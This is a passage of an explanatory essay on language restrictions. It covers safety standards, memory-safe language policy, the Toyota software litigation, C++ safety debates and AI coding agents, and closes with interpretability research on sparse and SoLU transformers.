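Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault could make a car accelerate by itself. Someone could die (3), people drive in the relevant conditions all the time (4), and few drivers could regain control (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If nearly every driver could easily stop the car, the controllability score would be 1, the total 8 and the level B.

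The level then determines how strongly the standard recommends each practice.

| Practice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language subset | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| No recursion | Recommended | Recommended | Strongly | Strongly |
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

ISO 26262 recommends proof much less strongly than language subsets, even at level D. A team that leaves out a strongly recommended practice must explain why its alternative works just as well. The standard is not a law, but carmakers write it into their contracts, so a supplier may have to follow it.

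These standards avoided several of the Ada mandate's problems. They apply only where failure is dangerous, they leave the choice of language to the developer, and competitors have to meet the same requirements. They also give assessors a reason to check compliance. But they mostly measure whether a team followed a process, and a certificate does not show how many faults remain.

### Advice on memory-safe languages

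Governments returned to the choice of programming language in the 2020s, this time because of security. Watson and colleagues list official publications that include NSA guidance and a February 2024 White House report on the foundations of secure software. The White House urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages but did not require them to.

The most specific advice came from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. In a list of bad security practices published in October 2024 and revised in January 2025, they called it dangerous to build new products for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a safe one would do. They advised makers of existing products to publish a "memory safety roadmap" by January 1, 2026, explaining how they would remove memory-safety flaws, starting with the most exposed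 code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. Products whose support would end before 2030 did not need one.

The advice soon became more accommodating. In June 2025 CISA and the NSA published a joint guide, announced in CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). They still called memory-safe languages the most comprehensive protection against such flaws. But CISA's *Memory Safe Languages* says the guide also covers the main obstacles to adoption and ways around them. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the agencies as acknowledging that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", for example in old systems or where a product depends on someone else's library.

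Companies that had published nothing by the deadline at the start of 2026 faced no penalty, because the advice was voluntary. That January, the White House budget office withdrew a policy that had required federal software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The policy had not required memory-safe languages, but it was one of the few tools the government could have used to make the advice a condition of sale.

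Advice may not be enough to make companies adopt memory-safe technology, according to Watson and colleagues. A company that adopts it pays immediately, while the losses from an attack come later and fall mostly on customers and the public. Buyers can't easily tell which products are safer, and sellers are rarely liable. Watson and colleagues therefore suspect a market failure, but before governments try to correct it, they want a standard that defines memory safety without naming a technology. A buyer could then demand, for instance, that a phone's operating system be strongly memory-safe within fifteen years, and the maker could use Rust, formal proof or special hardware to meet the requirement.

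Some of the 21 authors work on such hardware, so they would benefit from a rule that did not favour languages over hardware. The Ada mandate still supports their argument, because a rule that names one language can outlast the conditions that made it sensible.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, sets binding security rules for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and to follow up with details. From December 11, 2027, when the main requirements apply, they will also have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security fixes, normally for at least five years. The most serious violations can lead to a fine of €15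 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require memory-safe languages, and a manufacturer can comply with a product written entirely in C. But the Act makes flaws more expensive for manufacturers, who must fix and report them for five years. That gives them more reason to prevent flaws, and Google's results suggest that memory-safe languages prevent many. A company whose products rarely attract attackers may still find it cheaper to keep its C code and repair it when necessary. It is too early to tell which response will be more common.

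### The Toyota litigation

In a liability case, a court considers the software only after someone has been hurt. From 2009, many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars for floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and for pedals that could stick. Lawyers for some victims blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

NASA engineers examined that software for the US road safety regulator. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic cause for the dangerous accelerations, but said this did not rule one out. They had checked the code against 35 of MISRA C's rules and found more than 7,000 violations of 14 of them.

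A jury heard evidence about the software in the case of Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma in 2007. Bookout was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Michael Barr, the engineer after whom the BARR-C rules are named, studied the source code for the plaintiffs and testified that it contained more than 80,000 violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C. The plaintiffs' experts used such figures to argue that Toyota had not followed good practice and that its code probably had many faults.

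The total is weaker evidence than it sounds. The software had roughly 250,000 lines of C, or a little over 300 violations per 1,000 lines. Hatton's figures for ordinary commercial C work out at nearly 290, and most of those violations were harmless, so Toyota's code may have been fairly typical. MISRA published the 2004 edition in October of that year, about when the 2005 Camry went on sale, so Toyota's programmers could not have followed it. They could have followed the 1998 edition, but no law required them to, and Toyota had its own coding rules.

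Other violations mattered more because Barr could connect them to a way for the car to fail. The code broke MISRA C's rule against recursion. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of its stack, but Barr calculated 94% before counting the recursion. A stack overflow could overwrite data that the operating system used to track its tasks, one of which controlled the throttle. Barr's tests showed that if this task stopped at the wrong moment, the throttle could stay open, and some of the safety checks stopped with the task.

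This showed that the software could have caused the crash, but not that it did. Such a failure would leave no record in the car, and nobody could recover the state of its memory from 2007. The jury also did not have to decide whether breaking MISRA's rules had caused the accident. In October 2013 it found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and soon began talks to settle hundreds of similar claims. The $1.2 billion penalty Toyota agreed to pay the US government in 2014 was for misleading the public about the mats and pedals, and was unrelated to its code.

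The case gave manufacturers a reason to follow a coding standard even if they doubt it reduces faults. Lawyers can count violations, and a jury can understand that a company ignored its own industry's advice. A company with a documented justification for each exception is easier to defend. But liability is an uncertain incentive, since most software faults never injure anyone and few victims can pay experts to study source code for months.

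A new EU directive makes such claims easier. Member states must apply it to products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so victims can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. If the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption.

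## Restrictions that spread without a mandate, and those that did not

Java, TypeScript and eBPF each stop programmers from doing things they could do before, yet all three have spread widely without a regulator, court or government buyer requiring them. The committee that maintains C++ was also free to choose, and it rejected the strictest restriction proposed to it. TypeScript offers much less safety than that proposal, so the amount of safety doesn't explain which restrictions were adopted.

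### Java: paying in memory

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995. Java doesn't let programmers calculate memory addresses or decide when to free memory, which a garbage collector does for them. This spared programmers a tedious job that they often got wrong. The same compiled program also ran on different kinds of computers, and Sun gave the basic tools away.

In 2005, Matthew Hertz and Emery Berger measured how much time and memory garbage collection takes. They ran Java programs with several garbage collectors and with a simulated manager that freed each piece of memory explicitly, using records of earlier runs to decide when. With five times as much memory as explicit freeing needed, the best collector was as fast as explicit freeing. With three times as much, programs ran 17% slower on average, and with twice as much, 70% slower. Collectors have improved since then, but they still need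 spare memory to run fast.

The people who ran the programs paid for that memory. The cost was small for business software that spends much of its time waiting for a database. *Should C++ be a memory-safe language?* (Bauman, Doumler and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the C++ committee, describes a general pattern in which languages like Java give up performance for memory safety, while the safe part of a language like Rust gives up expressiveness.

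Java's overhead may matter more now that data centres are short of electricity. In *Poll*, a page of posts from his blog, Herb Sutter argues that this shortage favours efficient languages. He cites figures from the research firm SlashData that show C++ and Rust growing fastest among major languages from 2022 to 2025. Sutter has led the C++ committee for much of its history and wants C++ to do well. But he notes that Java gained about as many developers in one year as Rust has in total, so most Java programmers evidently still find the overhead acceptable.

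### TypeScript: a check that misses most bugs

JavaScript, the main language of web pages, lets any variable hold any kind of value. If a function expects a number and gets text, the mistake may only show up when someone uses the page. Microsoft's TypeScript, released in 2012, lets programmers declare what kind of value each variable holds. The compiler reports mismatches, then removes the declarations and produces ordinary JavaScript, so the checks don't slow the program when it runs.

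A team can convert its code to TypeScript one file at a time, and can turn off type checks on a value by labelling it `any`. Microsoft's published design goals for the language exclude a sound, or provably correct, type system in favour of a balance between correctness and productivity.

In a 2017 study, Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr took 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects and added type declarations to the code as it was before each fix. TypeScript would have reported 15% of the bugs. The study could include only bugs that had reached a project's shared code, so it missed any that TypeScript would have caught while the programmer was still writing the code.

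Developers had another reason to accept the work of writing declarations. Editors can use them to suggest the next word, find every use of a function, or rename it safely throughout a project. Programmers notice these benefits on the first day and don't have to count bugs to see them.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported that TypeScript passed Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become its most used language. TypeScript had about 2.6 million monthly contributors, roughly 66% more than a year earlier. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which develops TypeScript, but the figure is a simple count. GitHub partly credits popular web frameworks that now use TypeScript by default for new projects, so some of these programmers accepted the restriction without really choosing it.

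### eBPF: restriction as the price of entry

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls everything else, and a fault there can crash the whole machine. Before eBPF, a company that wanted the Linux kernel to filter network traffic in a new way had two main options. It could write a kernel module in C and risk a crash, or persuade the kernel's maintainers to accept a change and then wait for users to install the new version.

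Since 2014, eBPF has let people load small programs into a running kernel. Before a program can run, a tool called the verifier follows the possible paths through it and tracks what each variable could contain. The verifier rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is allowed and that the program will end. For example, it rejects a program that reads the 20th byte of a network packet without first checking that the packet is that long, even if every packet on that network is longer.

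Each program gets only 512 bytes of stack. The verifier originally rejected all loops, and since 2019 it has accepted only those it can check to the end. It also rejects any program that it can't finish checking within a million instructions, even a harmless one. Programmers often have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

Programmers put up with eBPF's restrictions because they could not otherwise run their own code safely in the kernel, whereas they accepted Java's because those saved them work. Companies now use eBPF to direct network traffic in data centres and to watch for attacks.

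eBPF also makes work for the kernel's maintainers, who have to look after a large and complicated verifier. Some bugs in the verifier have let a hostile program take control of the machine, and many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. Watson and colleagues still list eBPF among the techniques that can reliably contain faulty code, rather than just make an attack less likely to succeed.

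### The dispute over a safe C++

*Safe C++* (Baxter and Mazakas, September 2024) proposed adding a memory-safe subset to C++, with a compiler check modelled on Rust's borrowing rules. It cited US government warnings and Microsoft's estimate that memory-safe languages would prevent 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities. Baxter had already built a compiler, Circle, that showed the idea could work.

Old code could have stayed as it was, but the new subset needed new features and a new standard library, the collection of ready-made parts that nearly every program uses. Programs can corrupt memory by misusing many of the existing parts. For instance, C++ functions often take separate markers for the start and end of a list, and a compiler can't easily check that both belong to the same list. Bauman and colleagues call the library perhaps the greatest concern about a memory-safe C++. They think new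 safe interfaces could often reuse the old code underneath, but accept that the work may be significant.

That November, the committee's language group agreed on design principles that largely excluded Safe C++. According to *The two factions of C++* (Mond, 2024), the principles rule out "viral" annotations, such as Rust's lifetimes, which tend to spread from one function to the functions that call it. In *(Re)affirm design principles for future C++ evolution*, Sutter also warned against having ordinary and safe versions of the same basic type, because programmers would struggle to combine code that used different versions.

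When the safety group voted on priorities, 19 members preferred a lighter approach called profiles, 9 preferred Safe C++, 11 wanted both and 6 were neutral. Briefly's *Safe C++ proposal for memory safety flames out* reports that members saw Safe C++ as a fundamental redesign and worried about moving existing software to it. According to Slashdot's *C++ Committee Prioritizes 'Profiles' Over Rust-Style Safety Model Proposal*, Baxter had said by June 2025 that the work would not continue.

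A profile is a set of restrictions that programmers can turn on for their own code. Its main advocate is Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++. His *Note to the C++ standards committee members* (2025) explains why earlier attempts to define a plain subset of C++ failed. People wanted to ban pointer arithmetic in favor of bounds-checked lists, but programmers needed pointer arithmetic to build those lists. Stroustrup therefore recommends adding safer features first and then banning the dangerous ones, as Lockheed's rules for the F-35 did.

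Stroustrup warned that without profiles, each organisation would impose its own incompatible restrictions. He wanted the first profiles in the 2026 edition of the C++ standard, but the committee left them out. According to Sutter, the safety group decided in June 2026 to write a specification for the 2029 edition.

Bauman and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They argue that if a program can still have undefined behaviour, nobody can guarantee anything about what it will do, however many mistakes the profiles have removed. They want a subset with no undefined behaviour, mainly for new code. In November 2025 the safety group voted 18 to 2, with 5 neutral, to encourage a design along these lines. It had earlier failed to agree on specific designs, including Safe C++. Members seem to agree more easily on the goal than on what to give up for it.

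Even optional checks met objections. C++26 includes "contracts", which are preconditions and postconditions like SPARK's, but the people building a program can choose to have it ignore them. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that C++26 failed its first international approval ballot, mainly because of objections to contracts. All earlier editions had passed unanimously. In November 2026 the committee added a label that forces a program to stop if the labelled contract fails, and it expects to hold a second ballot.

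### Cheaper substitutes

Apple restricted about 4 million lines of C++ in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser, without waiting for the committee. Its engineer Oliver Hunt described the restrictions in *Subsetting and restricting C++ for memory safety*, which he presented in March 2026. Programmers may not do arithmetic on pointers or use unsafe conversions between types. Code that uses a shared object must visibly keep a reference to it, so that nothing else can free the object too early. Code that breaks these rules must go in marked regions, much as unsafe code does in Rust.

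| Rule | Share of code covered in under a year | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to lists and arrays | 94% | 0% |
| Conversions between types | 98% | 0% |
| Lifetime of shared objects | 90% | About 0%, but some code needed restructuring |

Hunt says the rules would have prevented most past attacks on WebKit. He does not explain in his slides how Apple measured speed, and the rules do not cover data races. The project still suggests that a large C++ program can gradually adopt a useful subset. It also supports Stroustrup's warning, since these are one company's private rules.

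A hardened standard library requires even less of programmers. They write the same code as before, and the library adds bounds checks like Rust's. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes turning these checks on by default across the servers behind Search, Gmail and its other services.

The checks slowed Google's services by 0.30% on average, down from 0.35% before engineers removed one unnecessary check. The checks revealed over 1,000 bugs, some more than a decade old, and Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%.

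Google paid for the extra computing itself. In a fleet of a million servers, 0.3% would equal 3,000 machines. It also spent more than a year on the change, starting with its tests, where it fixed hundreds of bugs before they could cause crashes for customers. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025), quoted by Sutter, reports that only five services opted out completely and that engineers turned off individual checks in just seven places.

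Bounds checks address the kind of fault behind 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers used in the decade before Google's report, so even perfect checks would leave the other 60%. The hardened library also can't check accesses that bypass it. All three major C++ libraries already offer some form of hardening, and C++26 will standardise it (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*). The standard version relies on contracts, which is one reason the dispute over them matters.

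Hardening makes stricter options harder to justify for a company with a lot of C++ code. It provides part of the benefit of memory safety while slowing programs by a fraction of a percent, so any further restriction has to be justified by the faults that remain. Google still treats hardening as a supplement to writing new code in memory-safe languages, which its Android team does.

### How AI changes the price

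The main drawback of strict languages is the extra time they take to program in, and coding agents may do much of that extra work. *C++ Needs to Catch Up, and Fast* (Falco, 2026) provides one data point. Vinnie Falco leads the C++ Alliance, a charity that supports the language, but in July 2026 he started a new AI development tool in Rust. Within fifty days it had 210,000 lines of Rust and 3,400 tests, with `unsafe` code allowed only where the program connects to other languages.

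That is 4,200 lines a day. Tokeneer's programmers wrote 203 lines of SPARK per person-day while coding, although their work included proofs. Falco had no C++ version of his project for comparison, and line counts don't measure quality.

Falco says memory safety had nothing to do with his choice of Rust, and agents' faster typing accounts for only a fraction of the speed. Most of the tool's abilities come from other people's libraries, which Rust programmers can add with a single line. He points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, has official libraries for ten languages, including Rust but not C++. Falco uses the example to call for better C++ libraries, but his account is more believable because he had every reason to prefer C++. Ada programmers, by contrast, got libraries from vendors late or not at all.

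Agents can also translate old code, as Google's rewrite of giflib showed, but connecting the new code to the remaining C++ is still difficult. *Comparing Rust to Carbon* (Alden, 2025) reports that Chandler Carruth, who works on an experimental successor to C++, does not expect Rust to offer a complete solution for working with C++ any time soon.

Agents may also make automatic checks more valuable. Sutter says he regularly hears from companies whose agents wrote code with far more vulnerabilities than a junior developer's code would have. These reports are anecdotal, but people can't carefully read hundreds of thousands of new lines in fifty days, so a compiler has to catch more of the mistakes.

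AI tools that find vulnerabilities affect the price of unrestricted code. Suppose that programmers add a flaws a year to a program, and that each flaw lasts L years on average before someone finds it. Over time, the number of hidden flaws settles at

a × L,

and people find a flaws a year. With 40 new flaws a year and Google's average lifetime of 2.5 years, the program has 100 hidden flaws. If AI cuts the lifetime to half a year, people start finding flaws at a rate of 100/0.5, or 200 a year. The rate then falls back towards 40 as the backlog shrinks, and about 20 flaws stay hidden.

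On these assumptions, AI makes old unrestricted code suddenly expensive, because either the owner has to fix many flaws quickly or attackers find them first. This surge in cost is temporary. In the long run, the owner has to fix as many flaws as its programmers add, and only better ways of writing code, such as a stricter language, reduce that number. The number could rise if agents write much more code in an unrestricted language.

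### Could proof make restrictions unnecessary?

In *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, Rochus Keller argues that AI removes the need for languages like Rust. He calls rewriting old software in Rust an expensive anachronism. Instead, AI agents would write formal specifications in a notation such as the B-Method, and tools would translate these into C and prove the result correct. People would no longer write C themselves, so its dangers for human programmers would not matter.

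Past proofs suggest that the restrictions would move rather than disappear. The best-known proved program in C is seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, whose proof took roughly 20 person-years. Its developers used a subset of C that banned, among other things, taking the address of a local variable, because such pointers would have complicated the proof. Similarly, the B-Method's tools produce code from only a limited part of its notation. AI can make a difficult proof easier, but restricting the program still reduces how much must be proved.

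Someone also has to decide what to prove. When Thales tried SPARK, its engineers got their first contract for a short numerical routine wrong. An AI can prove that a program meets a specification even when the specification is mistaken. Rust's compiler, by contrast, checks memory safety without any specification from the programmer.

Keller's argument is stronger against restrictions that exist mainly to help people avoid mistakes. A rule doesn't have to be convenient for an agent to follow it, so a company could let agents write in a language that most programmers would refuse to use. AI would then make restrictions both easier to adopt and, in some cases, less necessary, and it is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

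### Conditions for voluntary adoption

Java, TypeScript, eBPF and hardened libraries have four things in common. Each can be stated as a condition that a future case could contradict.

1. **Adopters could start without rewriting their existing software or waiting for new libraries.** This is false if a restriction spreads widely even though adopters must first replace most of what they have.
2. **Adopters themselves noticed a benefit within months.** This is false if a restriction spreads without outside pressure although its benefits go mostly to other people or take years to appear.
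3. **The cost did not fall on something the adopters were competing over.** Java's early users rarely sold their software on how little memory it used. This is false if companies willingly accept a restriction that makes their products clearly worse by the measure their customers compare.
4. **A tool enforced the rules.** This is false if a restriction that depends mainly on people reviewing code and approving exceptions spreads just as far without outside pressure. MISRA C partly fits that description, but customers and safety standards pushed companies to adopt it.

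Safe C++ failed the first condition because of its library. It probably also failed the second, because a company's customers get much of the benefit of fewer security flaws. Watson and colleagues expect a similar delay for strong memory safety in general. In their timeline, it becomes almost universal in ordinary new systems only between 2038 and 2047.

People adopted eBPF even though its verifier rejects any program it can't analyse. A way around the rules is therefore not a fifth condition for adoption, although TypeScript has `any` and Google's engineers could turn off checks.

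These conditions come from a few well-known successes, so it isn't surprising that they fit those cases. C++ will be a fairer test. If many large projects adopt a profile that requires restructuring most of their code, though no customer or regulator has asked for it, the first condition is wrong. If most projects leave the hardened library turned off, even though it slows programs by only about 0.3%, then meeting all four conditions is not enough.

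## AI models with simplified internal computation

Language subsets limit what programmers may write. Some AI researchers similarly limit what a neural network may compute, for example by letting only a few of its parts be active at once or by forcing most of its weights to zero. The network still finds its own concepts in training, unlike the language model Steerling-8B, whose makers specify which concepts it uses. The limits should make the network's concepts easier for people to recognise.

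### More concepts than neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result that is large when the neuron is active. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a model much harder to read than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

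The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, A scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which becomes zero. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each score only about 0.5. So errors occur only when concepts appear together. If each concept independently appears 1% of the time, two or more coincide about 0.03% of the time. A two-neuron network with one neuron per concept would have no room for C, so it would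 miss C whenever it appeared, which is 1% of the time.

This suggests that removing superposition from a network of a given size must make it perform worse. The networks without superposition are a subset of all networks of that size, so

lowest error without superposition ≥ lowest error with any arrangement.

The two sides are equal only if one of the best networks has no superposition. This seems unlikely, because training adjusts every weight to reduce errors and keeps producing superposition. Adding neurons may not eliminate superposition, because there may always be a rarer concept that the network could represent to reduce errors slightly.

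One objection is that the inequality compares the best possible networks, but training only finds good ones, and a restriction might help it find better ones. A more practical objection is that developers don't have to keep the network's size fixed. They could build a larger network and use only a small part of it at a time.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this with 35 small models trained on children's stories. They varied the width M (the number of neurons per layer, relative to a standard size) and the number K that could be active at once. They measured each model's loss, a standard score for errors in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The results roughly followed

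loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss, but making the layers 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, times wider cancels the increase.

That figure understates the resources the restriction required, because a model with 64 active neurons is already restricted. The main model, with 8 active neurons, was eight times as wide as an unrestricted model with the same loss. It calculates every neuron before discarding all but eight, so the extra width takes extra computation. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some existing designs widen their layers without increasing computation to match, but they did not test this with their own model.

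The restricted model's neurons were easier to read. An AI model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted model and 61% for the unrestricted one, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained an ordinary layer to imitate a restricted one, each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the readable neurons, much as superposition predicts.

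### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had tried to reduce superposition in 2022 without making the model larger. In an ordinary layer, a neuron's output depends only on its own total. They replaced this step with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest numbers. If one neuron has the value 4 and three have 0, SoLU leaves the 4 nearly unchanged. If all four have the value 1, it reduces each to 0.25. SoLU therefore weakens a concept spread over four neurons much more than a concept held in one, and during training this favors giving each concept its own neuron.

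On its own, the change reduced performance, as the argument about fixed size predicts. The models did only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a step called layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard overall size. This restored performance almost completely, and training slowed by less than 1%.

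To test readability, some of the researchers looked at 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each and judged whether one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 50 billion weights, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

The researchers could now recognise neurons for text in a particular encoding, for numbers that count people, and for the word "die" in German as opposed to English. They had made almost no progress on the first layers of ordinary models, but they easily understood many of the early neurons in SoLU models.

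Layer normalisation, the step that restored performance, may also have restored superposition. If SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, layer normalisation can enlarge it again. One researcher sorted about a thousand responses of a neuron that seemed to represent "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak responses were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The test was informal, but it suggests that the readable neurons existed alongside other features that had become harder to see. Someone who studied only the readable neurons could wrongly believe that they understood the whole layer.

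Elhage and colleagues also became more pessimistic about their measure later, because a neuron's strongest responses can have one meaning while its weaker ones have several. They had insisted on matching ordinary performance because a company would otherwise have to spend millions of dollars more to get an equally good model. They called that a "tough sell", even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic.

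### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons in small transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They started with every weight in use and tightened the limit during the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Limiting connections discourages superposition because a concept spread over many neurons needs many connections.

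The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=`. In another, it decides whether the beginning of a loop needs `in` or a colon.

For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. They used a method called pruning:

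1. They gave an on/off switch to every node, which is a single neuron or one of the channels that carry a single number into or out of part of a layer.
2. A node that was switched off stayed at its average value from the training data, so it could no longer carry information about the current text.
3. A training procedure adjusted the switches to keep both the errors and the number of nodes low.
4. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which is like giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

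The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

Among models of the same total size, a stricter limit on nonzero weights made a model less capable but gave it smaller circuits. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and had smaller circuits. This supports the objection that size need not stay fixed. However, the researchers could not keep the circuits easy to interpret once a model had more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

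### The string-closing circuit

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One sparse model matched the marks almost perfectly with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the model's first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects the mark and is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies it and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

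A later layer contains an attention head, a unit that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier token i a share of attention, aᵢ, and calculates

output = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ,

where tᵢ is the classifier's value at token i. The detector determines the shares, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark, and the output has the same sign as the classifier's value there. A positive output makes the model close the text with a double mark, and a negative output makes it use a single one.

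The explanation includes every step, but it covers only this task. The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Some of the nodes also have other meanings elsewhere in the training data. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Predicting a failure

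A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs `]]`, while an ordinary list needs `]`. The model detects opening brackets, and then an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If b of the n tokens are opening brackets, the result is proportional to

b/n.

A second attention head compares this with a threshold, and the model writes `]]` if the result is high enough.

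The average falls as the list gets longer, so this method can fail on long lists. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and the model correctly writes `]]`, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05 and it wrongly writes `]`. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also made the sparse model add an extra bracket to an ordinary list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

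The bracket circuit made the model easier to analyse, though it was harder to understand than the string-closing circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out to simplify the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Are the circuits faithful?

The sparse model is interpretable by design, but pruning happens after training, so the circuits it finds may be unfaithful to the model. Jacob Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using small models trained on English stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but also found that pruning can produce a circuit the model does not really use.

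In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that did a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man or boy and "when" after one about a woman or girl. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to choose the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people were always opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by choosing the pronoun opposite in sex to the second name. When both people were the same sex, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were nearly always wrong because they relied on the second rule, which the model was not using.

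Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's method may give more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also be larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted mistakes that the full model made.

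In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had an AI model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested whether the rule worked on new text.

| Model | Weights whose rule passed one test on new text | Weights whose rule passed reliably on ten samples |
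|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 17% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary general model | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights tested in OpenAI's model still have no reliable short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not everything the weight does.

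### Why sparse models need so much computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. At the same price per unit of computation, the sparse equivalent of an ordinary model that costs $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. By comparison, hardened C++ libraries slow Google's services by 0.3%.

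Much of the inefficiency of sparse models comes from hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip only about 60 trillion. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros instead of packed into solid blocks, so the model must either multiply many zeros or use the slower part of the chip. A chip designed for sparse models would help, but it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, so it could never be as compact as a chip for ordinary models.

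Training is also inefficient because the procedure has to calculate a possible change for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that end up as zero, to decide which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues think they can make training considerably more efficient, but they don't expect it to match ordinary training, and they consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. In a forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao (2025) describes the more modest aim of building a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

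A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still listed the extra computation and the difficulty of interpreting larger sparse models as limits of the method.

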